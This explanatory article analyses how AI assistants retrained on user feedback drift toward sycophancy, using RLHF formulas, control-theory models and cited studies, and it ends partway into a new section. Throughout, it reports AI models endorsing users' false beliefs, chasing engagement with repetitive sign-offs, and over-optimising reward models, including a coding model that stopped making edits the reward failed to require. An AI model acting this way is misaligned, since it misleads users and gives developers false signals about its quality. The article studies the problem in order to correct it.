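# Persistent Drift in AI Systems Retrained on User Feedback

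## How a system retrained on user feedback can drift

In an AI system that is repeatedly retrained, drift is a lasting change in behavior away from what the developer intends. Suppose a company retrains its chat assistant every month, partly on users' thumbs-up ratings. Users give more thumbs-up to answers that praise them or agree with them, so each month's training makes the assistant a little more flattering. Every few months the company notices and corrects the assistant, perhaps with new training data or a penalty on flattery, then continues the monthly retraining as before. Whether the flattery eventually disappears for good or some of it always remains depends on how it carries over from one release to the next and how the correction responds to it.

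Researchers call this kind of flattery sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy or good judgment. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, whether it adopts the user's stated opinions, and whether its advice protects the user's self-image when it should challenge that image. One model's scores can differ a lot across these tests. SmolLM3, a small open model, abandoned correct answers 43% of the time but sided with the user's opinion 92% of the time.

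A related problem is engagement-seeking, which is behavior that gets people to use a product more, or react to it more warmly, whether or not it helps them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta model toward answers likely to receive a heart emoji. When they gave that goal too much weight, the model produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so a fond goodbye is an easy way to get one.

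Whether any of this counts as drift depends on the target, which is the level of a behavior that the developer intends. A company that sells a companion app may want long conversations, in which case more of them would be a success by the company's own standard.

### One round of retraining

A chat assistant starts as a base model, a network pretrained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It can continue a document but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers use the term "post-training" for everything that follows. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. Engineers first fine-tune the base model to imitate ideal answers "written by humans or existing models". They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a set of prompts, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring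 answers more likely.

People cannot rate every answer a model produces in training, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. It usually learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair labeled. In the standard formula, if R(A) and R(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that people prefer A is 1/(1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))). If A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time.

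The assistant does not train on that score alone. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, the anchor. In the version that Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, use, the quantity to maximize is

R(answer) − β · log(probability of the answer under the current model ÷ its probability under the anchor).

The number β sets how strongly retraining keeps the system close to the anchor. An answer that the anchor would almost never give needs a much higher score for the retrained system to favor it.

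After training, the developer tests the model and releases it. OpenAI says that before each launch it runs a trial with a small number of users and compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. User reactions can therefore influence a round twice, first as a training signal and then in the choice of which candidate to release. Even a developer that never trained on thumbs-up ratings could select for flattery when making that choice. Users then react to the released model, and their reactions become material for the next round.

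Companies update their models at very different rates. OpenAI made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, can release a new version of its Composer model every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

User feedback differs from paid annotation, the older and more common source of preference labels. Annotators work through assigned examples under written guidelines, and a developer who finds that they reward flattery can rewrite the guidelines. Developers can't instruct users, who react when they feel like it, to a single answer, for their own reasons. Han and colleagues found that only about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's assistant received a heart, and they had to enrich their training set until messages with hearts made up 10% of it. Other signals are even less deliberate,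 such as whether a person continues the conversation, the mood of their next message, and whether they return the next day.

User feedback is seldom the only training signal, though, and its influence depends partly on the weight the developer gives it. In the same experiments, the rewards for helpfulness and safety, both based on annotators' labels, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on predicted hearts ranged from zero to 0.3.

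### What carries drift from one release to the next

Drift can most obviously persist in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If each round of training begins from the last release, the model starts with whatever it learned in the previous round. Composer is trained this way, with each cycle adjusting all of the current version's weights according to users' reactions. At one point the model began to ask clarifying questions where it should have made risky edits, because the reward included no penalty for leaving code unwritten. Jackson and colleagues report that the rate of editing fell until they noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward. This is a clear case of small updates moving a live system off target, though it was not sycophancy.

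In a simulation, Wolf and colleagues compared ways of starting each round of retraining. They ran four rounds on a small language model, with a much larger reward model standing in for human judges. When each round continued from the previous round's model, training went wrong early and did not recover. The model had learned to score well on the reward model used in training without improving by the larger one's standard. The most robust choice was to start every round from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before any reinforcement learning. A rollback or restart can therefore remove drift in the weights completely.

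Developers do not always build each release on the last. OpenAI says that each of its updates involves new post-training, which begins from a pretrained base model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes training for Meta's social chat characters that starts from a checkpoint of Llama 3.1, Meta's general-purpose model. If these assistants drift over several releases, the weights need not be what carries the drift from one release to the next.

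Drift can persist in stored data and in the reward models that developers train on those data. Some of the example answers used for fine-tuning come from existing models, which is consistent with OpenAI's description. Nie and colleagues create some of their examples by having candidate models answer recent user prompts and keeping the answers that score best. The next model can then learn to imitate an earlier model's manner, even when it starts from clean weights. Nie and colleagues also train their reward models on preference data that accumulate from batch to batch, so old judgments keep influencing training until someone removes them.

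Drift can also enter less visibly, through conversation logs. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues stripped every emoji from the text that the reward model scored, so that using emojis could not increase the reward. The average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model was copying the style of earlier turns in the logged conversations that served as prompts. Correcting the reward model had not addressed this source, so the team began cleaning the prompts as well.

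Yang and colleagues give a further reason to doubt that a restart is enough. They measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three families of open models. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. A developer who goes back to the base model and fine-tunes on the same examples would probably get much of the same behavior. These were small models that were not retrained on live user feedback, so the result shows that fine-tuning data can hold sycophancy, but not that users put it there.

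Developers could perhaps prevent most of this drift by filtering flattering examples out of the training data. In subliminal learning, however, a model picks up a trait from another model's unrelated output. In the experiments of *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student model trained on a teacher's number sequences often came to share the teacher's preferences or related ones. If this happened in ordinary post-training, reading the data for flattery would not find every example that encourages it. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, so it would be rash to conclude much from it here.

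Old data are not always harmful. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, keeping the preference data from all earlier rounds gave the best results. A fixed judge defined what was good and supplied the labels, so more data made the reward model more accurate. But if users' thumbs-up marks lean toward agreement, more of them would make the reward model better at predicting users' approval, which is the wrong target. The corrections for drift carried by old data are routine: remove or relabel data, retrain the reward model, clean the prompts, or give the user signal less weight.

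The last carrier is the users themselves. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Someone who has grown used to a warm and agreeable assistant may give a cooler one low ratings, which then feed into the next round of training. The evidence for this is weaker than for the other carriers. Yang and colleagues cite research linking sycophantic models to dependence, and a backlash from users who had come to depend on GPT-4o. But OpenAI's observation does not show that flattery changed what people asked for. Retraining the model does not directly change users' habits. A developer can change what the product encourages or which reactions it counts, but otherwise has to wait for those habits to change.

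A repair can change some of the carriers of drift and leave others as they were. When OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and then restored an earlier version of the model. New instructions alter what the current model writes but don't change any of the carriers, which are the weights, the logs, the reward models and the users. Restoring the earlier version replaces only the weights.

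### The loop as a control problem

Engineers have long studied systems that keep getting pushed off course. Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, use the thermostat as a familiar example. A sensor measures the actual temperature, and the thermostat compares it with the target set on the dial and switches an actuator, the heater, on or off. Cold air coming through a window is a disturbance, an outside influence that moves the temperature away from the target. In the retraining loop, the sensor is whatever test of sycophancy the developer runs, the actuator is the penalty or the new data, and the disturbance is the pressure from user feedback.

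Cruise control in a car shows the difficulty better, because a long hill is a continuing disturbance. Suppose the controller opens the throttle in proportion to how far the car is below its set speed. The car needs extra throttle to hold a steady speed up the hill, but the controller supplies it only while the car is below the set speed, so the car settles somewhat below that speed. Control engineers call the remaining gap the steady-state error. For a retrained assistant, it is the residual, the part of the drift that remains after the loop has settled, even though correction continues.

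This kind of proportional correction fades as the error shrinks. Integral correction adds up past errors, so it can keep the throttle open even when the present error is zero. Caltech's *Cruise control* combines the two in a simulated car and varies the car's mass by a factor of three. In every case, the speed approaches the target within about five seconds. The comparison makes AI developers' problem look easier than it is in one respect, because users may change in response to the assistant, whereas a hill does not get steeper when the driver switches on cruise control.

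One line of algebra is enough to put the retraining loop in these terms:

s(next) = (1 − a)s + d − u

The excess, s, is how far the behavior is above the target at the end of a round, so s = 0 means no drift. It could be measured in points on a test of flattery. The excess one round later is s(next). The push, d, is what one round of training on user feedback adds. The pull-back, a, is the share of the existing excess, between 0 and 1, that disappears each round without anyone trying to remove it, for instance because an anchor draws the model back toward an older one. The correction, u, is the amount the developer deliberately removes in that round.

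With no correction, u = 0. Suppose the push d is 1 point per round, the pull-back a is 0.5, and the system starts on target. The excess s is 1 after the first round. In the next round, half of that disappears and the push adds another point, which brings the excess to 1.5. The next two rounds bring it to 1.75 and 1.875. The increases shrink because the pull-back removes more as the excess grows. The excess settles at d/a, which is 2 here, because at that point the pull-back removes as much as the push adds (a × s = d).

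The starting point has no effect on where the loop settles. If the developer removes the excess once and then returns to the old routine, the excess climbs to 1, 1.5 and 1.75 over the next three rounds, and by the fourth it is most of the way back to 2.

The size of the excess depends heavily on the pull-back, a. With the same push and a = 0.1, the uncorrected level is 10, but the excess takes longer to get there and is about 7.2 after twelve rounds. With a = 0, nothing fades, so the excess rises by one point per round, reaching 12 after a year of monthly retraining, and grows without limit. (On a real test, the measured excess would stop growing once the score reached the maximum.) With a = 1, nothing survives from earlier rounds, but the excess is still 1 because the latest round adds its own push.

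Each carrier affects *a* or *d*. Weights that pass from release to release keep *a* low. Stored data and old reward models do too, even if the developer restarts from a base model every time. Changed habits among users would increase *d*.

The equation is an illustration and not a fitted model. The values 1 and 0.5 are there because they make the arithmetic easy, not because anyone measured them in a deployed assistant. It also treats the push as constant and sycophancy as a single quantity, and SmolLM3's scores of 43% and 92% are a warning against taking the second assumption very far. What it does offer is a common set of terms for three answers to the question about the monthly assistant:

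- A residual stays: as long as user feedback keeps rewarding flattery, correction that weakens as the flattery declines will settle at a level above the target.
- A well-designed correction removes the drift: if the developer measures the excess accurately and keeps applying the correction that past errors have shown to be necessary, the excess can settle at zero despite a constant push.
- The drift moves or grows: correction lowers the behavior that the developer measures, while the pressure from users finds another outlet or becomes stronger.

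## Why user feedback rewards agreement, and how strongly

The three answers all assume a push, d: each round of training on user feedback makes the assistant a little more sycophantic. The usual reason for expecting one goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), in which Sharma and colleagues found that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Such a preference need not change a model much, or at all. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, cite that result and work out when it does. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

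An answer counts as sycophantic here when the user's message conveys a false belief and the answer endorses it. Agreement with a true belief doesn't count, and neither does a mistake the model would have made without any hint of what the user believed.

### From a preference to a change in behavior

Training pulls the model toward high-scoring answers, while the penalty β holds it near the anchor. If training runs to completion, the balance between the two has a simple form:

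new probability of an answer = anchor's probability × exp(k × reward) ÷ Z

Here k = 1/β, so a larger k means stronger training and lets the model move further from the anchor. (Shapira and colleagues write β for this k.) Z is the average of exp(k × reward) over the anchor's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this idealized form, training only changes the probabilities of answers the anchor could already give. With k = 1, if one answer scores one unit above another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.72.

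The first theorem follows in two lines. The new rate of agreement is the average of agreement × exp(k × reward), divided by Z. Subtracting the old rate leaves

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(agreement, exp(k × reward)) ÷ Z

where the covariance runs over the anchor's answers to one prompt. It is positive if the answers that agree with the user tend to carry larger weights than the answers that correct the user. If the anchor always corrects a particular false belief, the covariance is zero, and training has nothing to amplify.

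When an answer either agrees or corrects, with nothing in between, the result is easier to read as odds. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average weight of the agreeing answers and m₀ that of the correcting ones. For weak training this reduces to

change in the rate of agreement ≈ k × p(1 − p) × gap

where p is the anchor's rate of agreement and the gap is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting answers. A positive gap means that a little training makes the model more sycophantic, and a negative gap means that it makes the model less so.

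Strong training can reverse the direction, because the exponential gives heavy weight to rare answers with high scores. Suppose that every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually good, score 5. The average correction scores 0.5, so the average gap favors agreement. Starting from a 30% rate of agreement, training with k = 0.1 raises the rate to about 31%. With k = 1, the rate drops to about 7%, although a developer who knew only the average gap would expect it to rise.

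The reward gap comes from the comparisons used to train the reward model. Only pairs that compare an agreeing answer with a correction show whether people prefer agreement. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer, then average these values. If the standard preference formula fits people's choices exactly, this average equals the reward gap.

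Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Suppose people choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, where it endorses something absurd. Agreeing answers win about 54% of comparisons, yet their average log-odds are slightly below zero. A few strong rejections can offset many mild preferences for agreement, provided the feedback records those rejections.

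People may prefer an answer that agrees with the user because they find it kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second reason makes the bias toward agreement worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they offer no experiment to test this. In a deployed assistant, thumbs-up ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt.

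### What the anchor does over several rounds

Suppose a model agrees with a certain false belief 30% of the time, so the odds of agreement are 3 to 7. If every agreeing answer receives a reward one unit higher than every correction, and k = 1, one round of training multiplies the odds by 2.72, raising the rate of agreement to about 54%.

Shapira and colleagues analyze a single round, but their formula also applies to later rounds once the anchor is known. If the developer keeps the original model as the anchor, the second round repeats the first and the rate stays at 54%. If each newly released model becomes the next anchor, every round multiplies the odds by 2.72, and the rate climbs to 76% after the second round and 90% after the third. A developer could also use an anchor halfway between the original model and the latest release on the log-odds scale.

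| Round | Original model stays the anchor | Anchor moves halfway | Latest release becomes the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| 2 | 54% | 66% | 76% |
| 3 | 54% | 71% | 90% |
| 4 | 54% | 74% | 96% |

These are cases of the retraining-loop equation, with d = 1 and the excess s measured in log-odds above the starting model. The pull-back a is 1 with a fixed anchor, 0.5 with a halfway anchor and 0 when the latest release becomes the anchor. The halfway column therefore levels off at 76%, while the last column keeps rising toward 100%.

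The same user preference can produce a modest, stable shift or near-total agreement, depending on a training choice that users never see. In Meta's experiments with heart reactions, Han and colleagues penalized departures from their starting model, the instruction-tuned Llama 3, but they report only one round of training. The table assumes that each round runs to completion and that the gap stays the same. In practice, training usually stops earlier, which would slow the rise in the last column but not prevent it.

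### The penalty that cancels the gap

If agreement earns too much reward, an obvious remedy is to subtract some. Shapira and colleagues work out how much. On prompts that convey a false belief, the developer deducts a fixed amount from the reward of every agreeing answer:

penalty = (1/k) × ln(m₁/m₀)

or nothing, if that number is negative. In the example m₁/m₀ is 2.72 and k is 1, so the penalty is one unit. Agreeing and correcting answers then gain equally from training, and the rate of agreement stays at 30%. This holds in every column of the table, as long as the penalty applies in every round.

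They also prove that this correction is the smallest possible. Of all the models that agree with the false belief no more often than the anchor does, the penalized one is closest to the model that ordinary training would have produced. The correction therefore preserves as much as possible of whatever else the model learned from the reward model.

The penalty cancels only the sycophancy that preference training would add, though, so the rate returns to the anchor's 30% rather than to zero. In the small open models that Yang and colleagues tested, most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began, so the remaining sycophancy could be large. In the example, lowering the rate to 10% takes a penalty of about 2.35 units, with 1 to offset the gap and 1.35 to push the model below its starting point.

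The calculation also assumes that someone can tell, for each training prompt, whether the user holds a false belief and whether the answer endorses it. Users often imply their beliefs without stating them, and an answer can endorse a belief by carefully leaving things out. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will make errors, which the model may learn to exploit during training. They did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy when a system picked the highest-scoring of several answers.

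### How large the gap is

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions and added either a mistaken hint from the user or an objection to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to agree with the user and 64 with instructions to correct the user. Three public reward models scored all the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

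The reward favored correction on most prompts, and the theory predicts that training on those prompts makes a model less sycophantic. A second experiment supported this prediction. The team had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. With more candidates to choose from, the chosen answer was sycophantic more often on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less often on the others.

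Reinforcement learning can still increase sycophancy overall. The same model was more sycophantic across the whole set of prompts after reinforcement learning than before it. Perhaps the prompts that favored correction had less room to improve, since the model already corrected the user on many of them. But this comparison covers only one pair of models. The measured gap may also partly reflect style, because the instructions that produced agreement probably also produced warmer responses, and the reward models may have favored that warmth. All three reward models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters, and were trained on collected preference comparisons rather than reactions inside a deployed product.

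Measured sycophancy can also rise after training because a model holds its answers less firmly, rather than because users sway it more easily. Either change can make it abandon an answer when a user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) examines 13 checkpoints from before and after post-training, and argues that post-training changes how firmly a model holds its answers far more than how strongly a user's claim sways it. If so, some of what looks like learned deference is lost confidence. Deference and confidence are connected in the formula for weak training, where p(1 − p) is largest when the model is undecided.

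Preference data give a more direct estimate of the gap. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers from three public datasets on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them. They then checked whether people preferred the more agreeable answer. The preferences came from crowdworkers who imagined they had written the requests (HH-RLHF), real users of a public site for comparing models (Chatbot Arena), and annotators in five countries (Community Alignment).

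| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 0.35 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 0.36 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 0.10 |

The last column is a rough conversion into units of reward: the logarithm of the ratio of the second column to the fourth, leaving out ties. The resulting gaps of 0.36 and 0.10 are about a third and a tenth of the gap in the worked example. With k = 1, a gap of 0.36 would raise agreement from 30% to 38% in one round, and a gap of 0.10 would raise it to 32%. If each release became the next anchor, the larger gap would need about three rounds to match the example's one-round increase. The effect depends as much on k as on the gap, so a gap of 0.36 with k = 3 has slightly more effect than a gap of 1 with k = 1.

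Even these figures probably overstate how much of the preference for agreement is sycophantic, because they include cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for agreeable answers was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as on valid factual claims. They conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter.

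The figures for false beliefs alone vary widely between datasets. On invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, the preferred answer in Chatbot Arena was more agreeable more often than it was less agreeable, by 23.4 percentage points. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred the more challenging answers. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to feedback from a deployed assistant because its voters judge answers to their own questions, so its larger margin fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts. The datasets differ in many other ways, including the models and the kinds of question, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Still, it is a reason not to use annotators' choices to estimate how strongly user feedback rewards agreement.

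Some pressure toward agreement comes from the written rubrics that language models increasingly use to score answers in training, rather than from users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model on each rubric and, separately, on a rubric that favored the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, models trained on the original rubrics wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposing rubrics. The difference had been only 0.3 points after 10 steps and was still widening when training ended. The team had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and training on randomly chosen values raised the rate in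 some cases and lowered it in others.

Agreement can also rise without any training. When the same team placed a short profile of the user directly before the question, the rate of wrongful agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A company that adds a memory feature between two releases could therefore wrongly blame the feedback loop for a jump in sycophancy. In the equation, such a jump is a one-time shift that does not accumulate from round to round.

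### What live users reward

Han and colleagues trained three versions of Meta's assistant that differed only in the weight given to predicted "love" reactions, and tested each on at least a million prompts from users. Compared with a weight of zero, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of love reactions by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. These are relative increases on a very low rate, so the larger one amounts to about three extra love reactions per 10,000 messages. The 9.7% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to about 19%.

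The model's behavior changed much more than the users' reactions did. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% at the lower weight and 2.8% at the higher one, and the repetitive sign-offs appeared only at the higher weight. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher.

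This is good evidence that a small weight on user reactions can change a deployed model's behavior in a single round, but weaker evidence about sycophancy, which the experiment did not measure. Han and colleagues mainly found that the model's language became more cheerful, and that hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Their model for predicting hearts was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. A reward that barely depends on accuracy does not directly teach a model to endorse errors, but it does little to discourage it from doing so.

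Different kinds of feedback can also change a model's behavior in different ways. Versions trained on hearts, which reward closing a conversation, asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training on continued chatting would presumably lead to more of them.

The best evidence that users reward agreement itself comes from controlled experiments. Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three, with 2,405 people in total, for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it. In the other two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a single reply. Across the experiments, people rated the quality of sycophantic answers 9–15% higher. In the live chat and one of the reading experiments, they also rated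 their trust 6–9% higher and their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher.

People rewarded the sycophantic chatbot even though it served them badly by the researchers' standard. After the live chat, participants it had endorsed were about 25% more convinced they were right and about 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair. If users mistake agreement for impartiality, asking them to rate honesty instead of quality may not remove the bias.

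Cheng and colleagues' design probably makes the incentive toward agreement look larger than the one developers face, because it compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition. Few companies would release an assistant that condemns its users' conduct by default. Drift depends on whether user feedback rewards an already agreeable assistant for becoming more agreeable.

### Whether the push is constant

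Naveed and Fain (2026) come close to testing this in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one with no special instructions, and two instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up correct 82% of the time, the default version 60%, and the most sycophantic version 9%.

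About 200 people then each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 on average for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version, and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the default. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the default on respect, satisfaction or trust, but with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small difference. The instructions changed the versions' tone as well as how much they agreed, so people may have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner more than its independence.

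Taken at face value, these ratings describe a push that is strong when an assistant is less agreeable than people are used to and fades once it is agreeable enough. The equation can accommodate this. Suppose the push falls steadily as the excess rises, so that d = d₀ − c × s. Then

s(next) = (1 − a − c)s + d₀ − u

and the fading push acts exactly like extra pull-back. Drift would stop by itself even with a = 0. With d₀ = 1 and c = 0.25, for example, it would settle at an excess of 4 instead of growing forever. This helps less than it may seem to, because the push is then strongest at s = 0, which is where the developer wants to keep the system. Each successful correction would bring the assistant back to the point at which users object to it most.

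Some users object to the flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written in the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. Users complained of gushing openings to replies and of business plans that the model approved whatever their merits. They tested it with deliberately bad ideas, compared its answers with those of rival products, and wrote instructions to make it blunter. By a keyword count, about 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern. Others, especially people dealing with trauma or isolation, said they wanted the affirmation.

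The researchers searched for posts about flattery and related themes, so the 9.5% is weak evidence about users in general. Complaints on Reddit also don't enter the training data. A user who complains there counts against flattery only by also pressing thumbs-down or leaving the product, and someone who fixes the problem with custom instructions may do neither.

The thumbs-down button is the most direct way for users to push back. OpenAI, which added thumbs ratings to its reward in 2025, has written that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This signal could be valuable because, in mixed pairs, a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild approvals. But a thumbs-down doesn't show what went wrong, since users can give one to a false statement or to a true one they didn't want to hear. Han and colleagues noticed that their reward model sometimes penalized justified refusals,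 because people seldom react warmly to them.

The available evidence suggests that developers would not escape the problem by training on longer-term signals, such as whether people come back. Such signals would help if flattery pleased people at first and drove them away later, but immediate approval and retention seem to rise together. Han and colleagues compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active in the second week. A love-reaction rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying active. The same increase in the thumbs-up rate was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already like a product are probably more likely both to react with hearts and to return. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues also expected to return more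 to the sycophantic model.

Neither study followed people for months, and the harm from bad advice might take that long to appear. In many tasks it may never become visible. Naveed and Fain had another group of about 200 people revise emails with help from the same four versions, and found no significant difference in the quality of the final drafts, so users of the accurate assistant had no better result to reward. Han and colleagues caution that retention is also hard to use as a training signal, because so little of it depends on any particular answer. A developer who switched from hearts to return visits would get a noisier version of d, and there is no good evidence so far that its sign would change.

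## The view that a residual remains as long as feedback rewards the behavior

The first of the three answers is that the assistant never quite returns to its target if users keep rewarding flattery for years and the developer keeps correcting it. The argument for this view is based partly on arithmetic about how developers are likely to correct drift, and partly on a theory of models that influence their own training data.

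### Correction that shrinks with the drift

Imagine a team that tests every release for flattery. It rewrites the answers that fail and adds the new versions to the next round's training data, in place of the examples from the round before. Many failures lead to many corrective examples, and few failures to few. This is roughly proportional correction, u = K × s, where K is how strongly the team responds to the excess it measured in the last release. The retraining-loop equation becomes

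s(next) = (1 − a − K)s + d

and the excess settles where one round leaves it unchanged:

s = d/(a + K)

With a push d of 1, a pull-back a of 0.5 and K = 1, the excess settles at 0.67, compared with 2 without correction. The correction removes two-thirds of the drift, but no value of K would remove all of it.

As with the car on the hill, the correction shrinks with the error while the push continues. Feedback adds one point to the excess each round, so the excess holds steady only if the correction and the pull-back together remove one point. Both are proportional to the excess, so they can do this only when it is above zero.

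The textbook chapter *PID Control* derives the same result for industrial controllers, and its formula reduces to d/(a + K) in the notation used here.

The first results of such a correction can mislead. If the team begins when the excess is 2, the next five releases have an excess of 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75 and about 0.63. The first corrected release is on target, so a team that stopped testing there would think it had solved the problem.

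The team could respond more strongly, but only up to a point. If a + K is greater than 1, each correction overshoots and the excess swings from one side of its final level to the other. If a + K is greater than 2, the swings grow. With K = 2 in the example, an excess of 2 becomes −2, then 4, then −5, so the assistant would alternate between flattering users and contradicting them. In the simulations in *PID Control*, a stronger response also gives a smaller error but more oscillation. Since a + K has to stay below 2, the residual in this loop is always more than d/2, or half of what one round of user feedback adds.

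### Correction every few rounds

A developer may also leave the drift alone for several rounds and then remove much of it at once. Suppose that nothing fades by itself (a = 0), that k rounds pass between corrections, and that each correction removes a fraction c of the excess. Once the pattern has settled, a correction at the peak leaves (1 − c) × peak, and k rounds of user feedback then add kd and bring the excess back to the same peak. So peak = (1 − c) × peak + kd, which gives

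peak = kd/c

low point = (1 − c)kd/c

average = kd(1/c − 1/2)

The average excess is halfway between the low point and the peak, because the excess rises steadily from one to the other. With d = 1, corrections every four rounds and c = 0.8, the low point is 1, the peak is 5 and the average is 3. If the system starts on target, it settles into this pattern quickly, with the first three peaks at 4, 4.8 and 4.96.

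| Rounds between corrections | Share removed | Low point | Peak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 100% | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

A complete reset every four rounds lowers the average excess only from 3 to 2, because the drift starts again in the next round. Correcting twice as often, even with the original incomplete correction, lowers it to 1.5.

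The timing of tests matters as much as the timing of corrections. Developers naturally test just after a correction to find out whether it worked, which is when the behavior is at its lowest. After a complete reset, the test would accurately score the model at 0, but users would encounter an average excess of 2 over the following months, before the next reset.

Some pull-back lowers all of these numbers but makes the correction look less useful. With a = 0.5 and the other values as before, the excess falls to 0.38 after each correction and returns to 1.90 four rounds later, compared with 2 if there had been no correction.

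The bottom row of the table also shows that a developer who corrects every new model before releasing it would only release models at the low point, an excess of 0.25. If each correction were complete, every release would be on target. The periodic argument therefore depends on developers leaving some rounds uncorrected or missing part of the excess when they correct.

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of periodic correction, though within single conversations and not across retrainings. The researchers had language models play customers with a fixed goal, such as changing a flight. At each turn they measured how far the model's word probabilities differed from those of GPT-4.1, which knew the goal. The difference did not keep growing as the conversation went on. They fitted a straight line to its change per turn, which amounts to estimating d and a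 in the retraining-loop equation, and calculated where it would settle. For a small Llama model, that level was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6, about 14% lower, when the researchers restated the goal at the fourth and seventh turns. In some cases the drift resumed after a reminder, and they conclude that such interventions "cannot eliminate drift entirely".

The pattern matches the formulas well, but the remaining level is weak evidence of a residual. A small Llama model would never reproduce GPT-4.1's word probabilities exactly, so some difference would remain even if it followed its goal perfectly. The experiment also changed no weights, and no users rewarded the drift. The results make it more plausible that a simple equation of this form can describe drift in language models, but they do little to show what happens over months of retraining.

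### Models that influence their own training data

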